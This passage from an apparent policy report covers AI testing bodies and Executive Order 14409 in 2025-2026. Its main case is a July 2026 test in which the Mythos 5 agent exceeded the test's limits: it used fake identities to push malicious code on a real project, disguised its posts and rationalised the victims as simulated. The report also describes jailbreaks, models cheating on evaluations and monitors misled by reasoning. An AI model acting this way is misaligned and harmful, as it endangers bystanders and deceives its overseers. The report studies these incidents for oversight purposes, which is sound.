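CAISI's published work suggests that the small centre coped by relying on partners. Universities and other agencies helped to build its private benchmarks, British red-teamers helped to design its hijacking attacks, and Gray Swan recruited the 400 contestants. In early 2026 CAISI also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. Such partnerships save money, but a centre that depends on them has less control over what it tests and when.

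The House Science Committee's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, one of the bills that lapsed in January 2025, would have established a similar centre by law. In January 2026 the committee questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as it prepared to renew the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, under which NIST developed its risk framework.

By June, the House Science Committee (2026) had drafted a bill that would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST no later than 60 days after enactment. The new name kept CAISI's initials but replaced "Standards" with "Security".

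## The UK AI Security Institute, 2025 to 2026

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (still UK AISI for short) in February 2025, four months before Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name of its American counterpart. UK AISI then published far more about leading American models than the American institute did. In July 2026, one of its tests led to an attack on a real software project, which raised the question of who oversees the testers. Parliament has passed no law that requires companies to submit models for testing or governs how the institute tests them.

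### The change of name

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". He gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. The UK government also announced a team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

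The timing encouraged people to see the renaming as political. Days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris AI summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) quoted this alongside Kyle's remark that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". On the day of the renaming, the government also agreed to work with Anthropic on using AI in public services, which made it a partner of a company whose models its institute was supposed to examine critically. Meyer (2025) covered both announcements in one article, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

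The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the industry, objected to a new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It saw the government turning towards military and security uses of frontier models, and argued that the models' vulnerability to cyberattack could endanger national security.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. The institute's later output mostly supports him. UK AISI kept studying how models influence people, publishing work on chatbots and voters, political persuasion, and models' tendency to flatter their users. It also expanded its research on loss of control, which Lutnick had left out of the American mandate. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself to other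 computers. However, its list of posts since the renaming includes none on discrimination, which was part of its founding plan.

### Money, staff and access

UK AISI is still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Dunton (2026) described it that way in August 2026 in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, and so did the institute's website in November. Reports that it is now under the prime minister's office appear to be wrong, although the taskforce it grew out of reported directly to the prime minister.

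The institute's budget in 2025 was about £66 million a year, and it had more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. It also pays for outside research. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, had raised £27 million with its partners and chosen 60 projects. Adam Beaumont was the institute's director at the end of 2025, and Henry de Zoete was its chief executive a year later.

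Access to unreleased models remains voluntary. The institute has continuing arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and added Microsoft in May 2026. These arrangements can give it extensive access. For an investigation in autumn 2026, its staff read the full written reasoning of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, with the companies' filters against cyber misuse turned off. But a company can still withhold a model, as Anthropic did with a later Claude.

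Until the end of 2025, the public saw little of what this access produced. AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, but its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had mainly shared the results within government and with the companies.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The institute published its first public overview on 18 December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists its subjects as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. Besides the rise in apprentice-level cyber scores described earlier, UK AISI measured these changes:

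- **Expert cyber tasks:** In 2025 a model completed, for the first time, a task that would normally need a person with more than ten years' experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months.
- **Software:** Models completed hour-long tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.
- **Biology:** Non-experts who used a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus from its genetic sequence as those who had only the internet.
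- **Self-replication:** The best success rates on simplified tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.
- **Safeguards:** Testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. They needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

The biology result is the most informative about danger because it comes from a human uplift study. But it concerns a written plan, and a person with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. The replication tests measure separate steps, such as obtaining computing power, so a 60% score doesn't mean a model could escape and spread in 60% of attempts.

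The jailbreak figures are encouraging, but they cover only two models and one team of attackers. The UK government noted that every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass and that protection varied between companies. In February 2026 the institute's researchers described an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation weakens a defence even if an expert would need seven hours to break it by hand.

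By May 2026 the institute had found that the doubling time in its cyber trend was shortening and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It also reported in 2026 that letting agents use more computing power changed both their scores and how fast frontier models appeared to improve.

### Cyber ranges

In 2026 the institute relied increasingly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. A capture-the-flag puzzle usually tests one skill on one machine, but on a range an agent has to find a way in, steal credentials, move between machines and recover from its mistakes, so it can fail at many points. In March the institute reported on seven models it had tested on two ranges.

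"The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten, and in three of ten on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between three successes and six.

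The Last Ones was designed with a path for an attacker to find. This made the result hard to apply to real companies, whose networks contain only accidental weaknesses. UK AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

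On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run without human help. The table uses figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
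| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of using the model | – | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. De Zoete wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

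Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, though not of a perfect one. A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). GPT-6 Astra's record is slightly weaker evidence because it leaves out runs that did not finish. If some of those runs stopped because the model was doing poorly, its real success rate is below 100%.

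Several test conditions limit how far the result applies to real networks. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, with its cyber safeguards off, so a member of the public could not simply have repeated the attack. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company's security staff might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack and shut it out. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the test showed a large increase in ability, but not that anyone can use the public version to break into a company's network.

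That is a fair reading, but the missing defenders and the setup error matter more than the missing safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on a range that two newer models completed every time, so the improvement is real even if the range was easier than planned. Safeguards protect the public only while the developer controls the model. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, people could download a model of similar ability during 2027 and remove any safeguards it had.

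The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" and urging them to reassess their defences. UK AISI also said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", a threshold in the company's own safety rules. A public tester had thus independently checked a developer's judgment about its own product, which testers had avoided doing in the 2024 reports on Claude and o1.

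### The attack on a real project

On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

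The agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5, was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had begun looking for help outside it. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the real target may later install. The agent researched the program's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding assistants, run harmful code.

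The maintainer refused the change. Another person, who was suspicious of the code, opened it in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

The exercise compared an existing range with a new one and involved 122 runs by seven models. UK AISI found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in ten runs:

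| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts. So the nine Mythos 5 runs can't be counted as nine separate decisions to attack strangers.

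No agent broke out of its isolated computer. The institute had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' filters. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. Some prompts also contained errors that left no apparent solution within the rules, although Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when it had everything it needed. The actions began on 25 July and continued for three days before a general network alarm detected them, because nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

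The attack is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because a government body disclosed it, blamed much of it on its own decisions and had no product to sell. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools.

### Replaying the attack

UK AISI and Anthropic each investigated why Mythos 5 had carried out the attack, and published their findings on 23 October. During the test, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the evidence had really suggested that they were, the attack would have been an honest mistake.

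In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by restarting the model just before it submitted the malicious code. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, then either let the model continue the task, with a simulator answering its commands so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

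The researchers made up to 16 edits, each adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test or that the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

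A plain prohibition therefore prevented most of the attacks, but evidence about who would suffer did not stop any. This supports giving agents explicit rules, which the July test had not done. However, the rules still failed 12% of the time, which is much too often for them to be the only protection.

The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Another, circular argument was that no proper exercise would require an attack on a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise.

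All the bad arguments favoured continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions let a model finish its task, though they had no access to the details of the training.

To see whether the problem was limited to one model, they gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios in which a supply-chain attack on an outsider was possible but forbidden. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason models gave in their written reasoning for not doing so.

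| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or rules |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or rules |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or rules |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because a model that stops only at an obstacle may go further once it is more capable. OpenAI's later models did attack more often. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs, so longer tests might have raised its attack rate.

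Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think their data can settle the question. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra might behave better when it thinks the consequences are real, since it correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated.

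The gap between what models said and what they did also depended on which question the researchers asked. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they had said a real person would be harmed. The gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, which showed the gap with both questions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 43 runs affected real people or organisations and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also pointed out that the test ran without the cyber safeguards on its generally released models. Those safeguards might have blocked the attack in ordinary use, but they would not have corrected the reasoning behind it, and such reasoning can mislead monitoring software. In an earlier incident,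 Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed an attack because the model's written reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

### The duties of a public tester

To measure the most a model can do, testers have to remove its safeguards, set it a hard goal and make the surroundings realistic, which would be reckless in any other setting. In July 2026, a government body, either their own country's or a foreign one, put at risk strangers who had not agreed to take part.

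The institute had some warning. In April it reported that an agent in one of its isolated test systems had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. On 21 July, a week before the alarm, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. The institute accepts that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

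The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also building finer controls on where an agent can connect, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. These changes follow the principle that containment should not depend on a model behaving well. Restricting internet access makes evaluations somewhat less realistic, since an attacker outside the laboratory has the whole internet, but testers can keep most of the realism by copying the necessary tools into a closed network.

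A public tester also has a duty to the people its tests affect. The institute published its first account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted, and began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. It also shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review. That review matters because the organisation that ran the test and the company that built the model conducted the two main investigations, and each had reason to emphasise the other's role.

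No law specific to AI testing required any of these steps. The institute chose to investigate and disclose the incident, and another body could have published less. Järviniemi and colleagues want evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any alarming result, because most tests are simulations.

### The missing statute

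The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. Later that year Kyle said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The Guardian reported in February 2025, the month of the renaming, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration.

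That reason still applies, because nearly all the models the institute most wants to test come from American companies, which the Trump administration wants to shield from foreign regulation. Voluntary access has also worked well enough to weaken the case for requiring it by law. A company that now lets British testers turn off its safeguards and read its models' reasoning might offer only the legal minimum under a statute. It could also delay releasing its models in Britain, a much smaller market than the European Union.

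Voluntary access is least dependable when the stakes are highest, because a developer with an alarming model or a close race to win has the most reason to refuse. British ministers currently have no power to require access. A law could give the institute a right of access and, in return, impose duties on it, such as reporting accidents and containing its tests. Writing particular tests into such a law would be unwise because they can quickly become outdated. The institute's hardest public benchmark in April was a weakly defended network, and by December models had beaten the benchmark that replaced it.

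A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered indirectly on 30 November in a statement published by his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill.

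Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a G20 agreement could reach developers that a British statute could not. But both governments would have to accept the text, which will probably make it general, and a statement of principles would not give British testers the right to access a model. Waiting for an agreement also leaves the institute dependent on the companies' consent. Ministers could pursue both a statute and an agreement, since a domestic right of access would not prevent an international one and might show other governments how independent checks can work.

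## Executive Order 14409 and classified testing, April to June 2026

In April 2026, the British institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed its simulated attack on a company. Anthropic had already decided against a general release because the model was so good at breaking into software. Donald Trump had begun his second term by revoking Biden's testing requirements, but eight weeks after Anthropic announced its decision, he signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine such models early.

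### Claude Mythos and the change of policy

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The makers had already fixed these examples, so outsiders could check them. Anthropic withheld the details of many other flaws until a fix existed.

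Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could then look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. No American law required Anthropic to restrict access, and Anthropic wrote in the safety report published with the model that its own rules on catastrophic risk had not required it either.

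Officials therefore depended on one company's judgment, and the next company might judge differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to Mythos in hacking ability, and OpenAI released it to a wider group of users. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies. OpenAI's programme did not get the same scrutiny. The administration opposed AI regulation, yet it was already deciding who could use a commercial model, without written rules.

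Cyber risk was also easier for this administration to accept than most other AI risks. A model that finds flaws in every major operating system threatens the government's own networks but can also help defend them. The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, argues that growing AI capabilities create security problems that government and industry have to work on together. It contrasts this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

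Mythos was only one cause. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a separate plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI before federal, state and local governments used it. One source said work on the plan had started before Mythos came out. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the companies cooperated to avoid harsher measures and to get defensive tools to security teams sooner.

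### The agreements of 5 May

On 5 May CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the 2025 action plan. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson's confirmation that these were the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI could now expect to see unreleased models from five developers, though not from Meta.

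The agreements cover joint research and evaluations before and after release. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none at all, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, which addressed a weakness. Kahn notes that CAISI's own staff do not necessarily have access to secret information or the advanced cyber skills of the security agencies. In its announcement, NIST did not say how long CAISI would have with each model or what would happen if CAISI objected to a release.

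By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some evaluations of leading unreleased models. It had published only a handful, and most of the recently published ones were about Chinese models.

The centre also lacked stable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who left after four days, reportedly under pressure.

### The cancelled signing

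The White House briefly considered going further. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying a process in which developers would release new models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

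The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the tests, but the intelligence agencies wanted to run them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) mentions an early option that would have put the NSA, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence in charge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already leading much of the response to Mythos, which probably explains why the order gives the Treasury so much to do.

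The draft asked developers for up to 90 days of early access. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of the leaders of the main AI companies. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), the White House cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington. Trump said he didn't want anything to "get in the way" of the country's lead over China.

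David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called the president that morning. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. But the industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic had backed the draft, and xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI 16 days earlier. An industry source also asked Axios whether a company that gave the US government a model for 90 days could still share it with allied governments for their own tests. A limit on sharing would have affected the British institute most.

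Other supporters of the president wanted more regulation. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had just urged him to require that the government test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79% supported government testing before release and 87% supported a power to block dangerous models.

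Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found it nearly identical to the May draft, except that the 90-day period had been cut to 30 days. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats the clause ruling out mandatory licensing as a second concession, but Frazier and Rozenshtein had already quoted that clause from the leaked draft a week before the signing.

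### The text of the order

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals first with the defence of computer networks and then with the testing of models. The due dates in the table are those calculated for each task in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Task | Lead | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
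| Give priority to defending national security and military systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Defense Department | 2 July |
| Issue directives to protect civilian federal systems, and help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | CISA | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | White House budget office | 2 July |
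| Create the classified benchmark and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Design the voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Expand cybersecurity hiring | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |

Section 3 of the order requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST). The order's next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA.

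Most commentators take this to mean that the director decides whether a particular model qualifies. Read literally, though, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, which is the only thing to be determined under the previous sentence. On either reading, the director must consult several officials but does not need their agreement. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is not on that second list, so the order does not guarantee it any input at this stage.

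Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that will receive the model early to find and repair weaknesses in important systems. The order sets no criteria for choosing these partners.

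Executive Order 14409 counts the 30 days back from the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Public release comes later, after an interval that the order does not specify. Many reports get this timing wrong. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) puts the 30 days before publication, and *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) puts them before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still meet the order's terms.

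The Treasury is to run a clearinghouse, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and infrastructure operators, that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps distribute fixes. Without coordination, several teams with similar models may find the same flaw and overwhelm a small group of volunteers with duplicate reports.

Sara Ann Brackett, one of the contributors to deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues' article, doubts that the Treasury is the right host. NIST already runs a National Vulnerability Database, which has a very large backlog, and CISA has duplicated some of its work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Finding flaws may be easier than getting them fixed. Ferren and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that school districts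 and water plants often fail to install existing repairs.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but they may still be able to restrict models under other laws, such as those on exports, because section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers.

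### An imaginary model under the order

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model called Heron. It plans to give Heron to selected partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. If the company takes part at every stage, the process would run as follows:

1. **Enquiry.** In August the company asks the government whether Heron is likely to be a covered frontier model. It can't work this out for itself because the threshold is secret.
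2. **Designation.** Officials compare Heron's results with the threshold, and the NSA's director designates it as covered, on the usual reading of the order. The agencies share their assessment "as appropriate", so the company may learn the decision without learning which abilities led to it.
3. **Government access.** Testers can have Heron from 1 September, 30 days before the partners. Under the May draft they could have had it from 3 July. The two sides still have to agree on who may use the model and how to protect it from theft.
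4. **Choice of partners.** The company and officials select, for example, a large bank, a maker of hospital software and the volunteers who maintain a common web server.
5. **Partner access.** From 1 October the partners use Heron to examine their own systems. The web server's volunteers find a serious flaw, and the clearinghouse checks it and helps to get a repair to users.
6. **Public release.** On 1 November the company releases Heron. It doesn't need the government's approval under the order, even if the September tests went badly.

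The company could also have released Heron in August without telling anyone, and the order would not have prohibited or penalized this. If officials found Heron alarming, they would have to persuade the company to wait or rely on some other law.

The example also shows that Sacks's claim that 30 days would cause no delay does not hold for every developer. If the company had planned to release Heron to everyone on 1 October, adding a partner stage would have delayed the release by a month. A developer that already gives partners a preview could give the government access while it finishes its own tests, and might face no delay.

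### Comparison with Executive Order 14110

| | Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Computing power used in training, at first more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Cyber capabilities above a set threshold |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; escape from human control | Cyberattacks |
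| Lead agency | Commerce Department, with test guidance from NIST | Treasury, NSA and CISA design the process; the NSA's director makes the determination |
| Legal force | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary participation |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and the results of companies' own tests | Access to the model itself |
| Publicity | Published thresholds and guidance; confidential company reports | Published order; classified benchmark and threshold |

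Neither order required companies to get approval before releasing a model. Biden's order required developers to submit documents, while Trump's lets government experts test the model themselves, but only if the developer agrees. The experts could learn far more from testing a model than from reading documents.

The newer trigger is better in one respect, because a capability test can catch a small model that is very good at hacking. But officials lose the advance notice of large training runs that Biden's reports gave them. Developers also lose certainty, because they can't calculate a planned model's result on a secret benchmark the way they could calculate whether it would pass 10^26 operations.

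Critics of Biden's order had worried that a government file on large computing clusters would attract foreign hackers. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about the new order, since federal systems may come to hold sensitive details about models and data on cyber threats. The potential loss is larger this time because attackers can immediately use a description of an unrepaired flaw, while a list of clusters only helps them find targets.

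### Whether companies can simply decline

Senator Bernie Sanders said the order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Just Security also objects that the order reaches only developers who choose to cooperate, when a safety regime needs to bind unwilling ones. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, concede that a company that takes part may release its model later than a rival that doesn't. Developers in the closest races may therefore have the most to gain from skipping the tests.

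Ferren and Nguyen nevertheless expect the leading American companies to participate, if only to prevent stricter rules. This was a reasonable expectation in June 2026, because five developers had already agreed to tests by CAISI, and at least two of them had been willing to accept 90 days. The president also had few alternatives, since a compulsory test would have required a statute.

The objection is therefore better directed at Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, welcomed the order but wanted to "go farther" with a bill he had introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The bill would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. Even a statute would leave gaps, because American law has little power over a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download. Ferren and Nguyen report that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style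 reasoning about vulnerabilities with downloadable models.

A willing company might still give the testers too little time. Raul Brens Jr., writing with deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, notes that Washington took about two months to organise a response to Mythos and asks whether 30 days is enough. The British institute's planned schedule for testing in 2024 suggests that a month is enough for a round of expert evaluation. A month is a short time to repair thousands of flaws, though the partner stage that follows would provide more time.

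### Whether companies dare to decline

Other critics think the order is too strong. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute argued that even a company that refuses to share its model can't refuse the label "covered frontier model", which the NSA assigns using a test that outsiders can't see or contest. This is true once a model is on the market, but before release the NSA can't run its benchmark on a model it doesn't have. A developer that shares nothing with any agency can therefore avoid the label until launch, when it is too late for early access.

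Indirect pressure is more plausible. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that once most competitors join a voluntary scheme, staying out can harm a company's reputation, and the scheme becomes the expected standard of care. The order doesn't specify consequences for companies that decline. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) suggests that this leaves agencies free to create incentives, and that voluntary standards could become conditions of government contracts. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) supports the voluntary design but warns that it could favour established companies, which can more easily afford to deal with several security agencies.

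On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and two weeks later OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and says the export controls contradict the order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the result as licensing, and says that even the administration does not seem to know what a company must do to get approval.

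The charge of contradiction is legally too strong, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and the government imposed the export controls under other powers. The clause therefore gives companies very little protection, and a developer that has just seen a competitor lose access to its customers will not treat a government request as optional.

It is less clear that the order caused this pressure. The White House had reportedly restricted access to Mythos before Trump signed the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in May that cancelling it would leave companies dealing with officials through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. A written process could have replaced those informal demands, but only if companies knew the criteria and could rely on the answer, and the order guaranteed neither.

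### A test for cyberattacks alone

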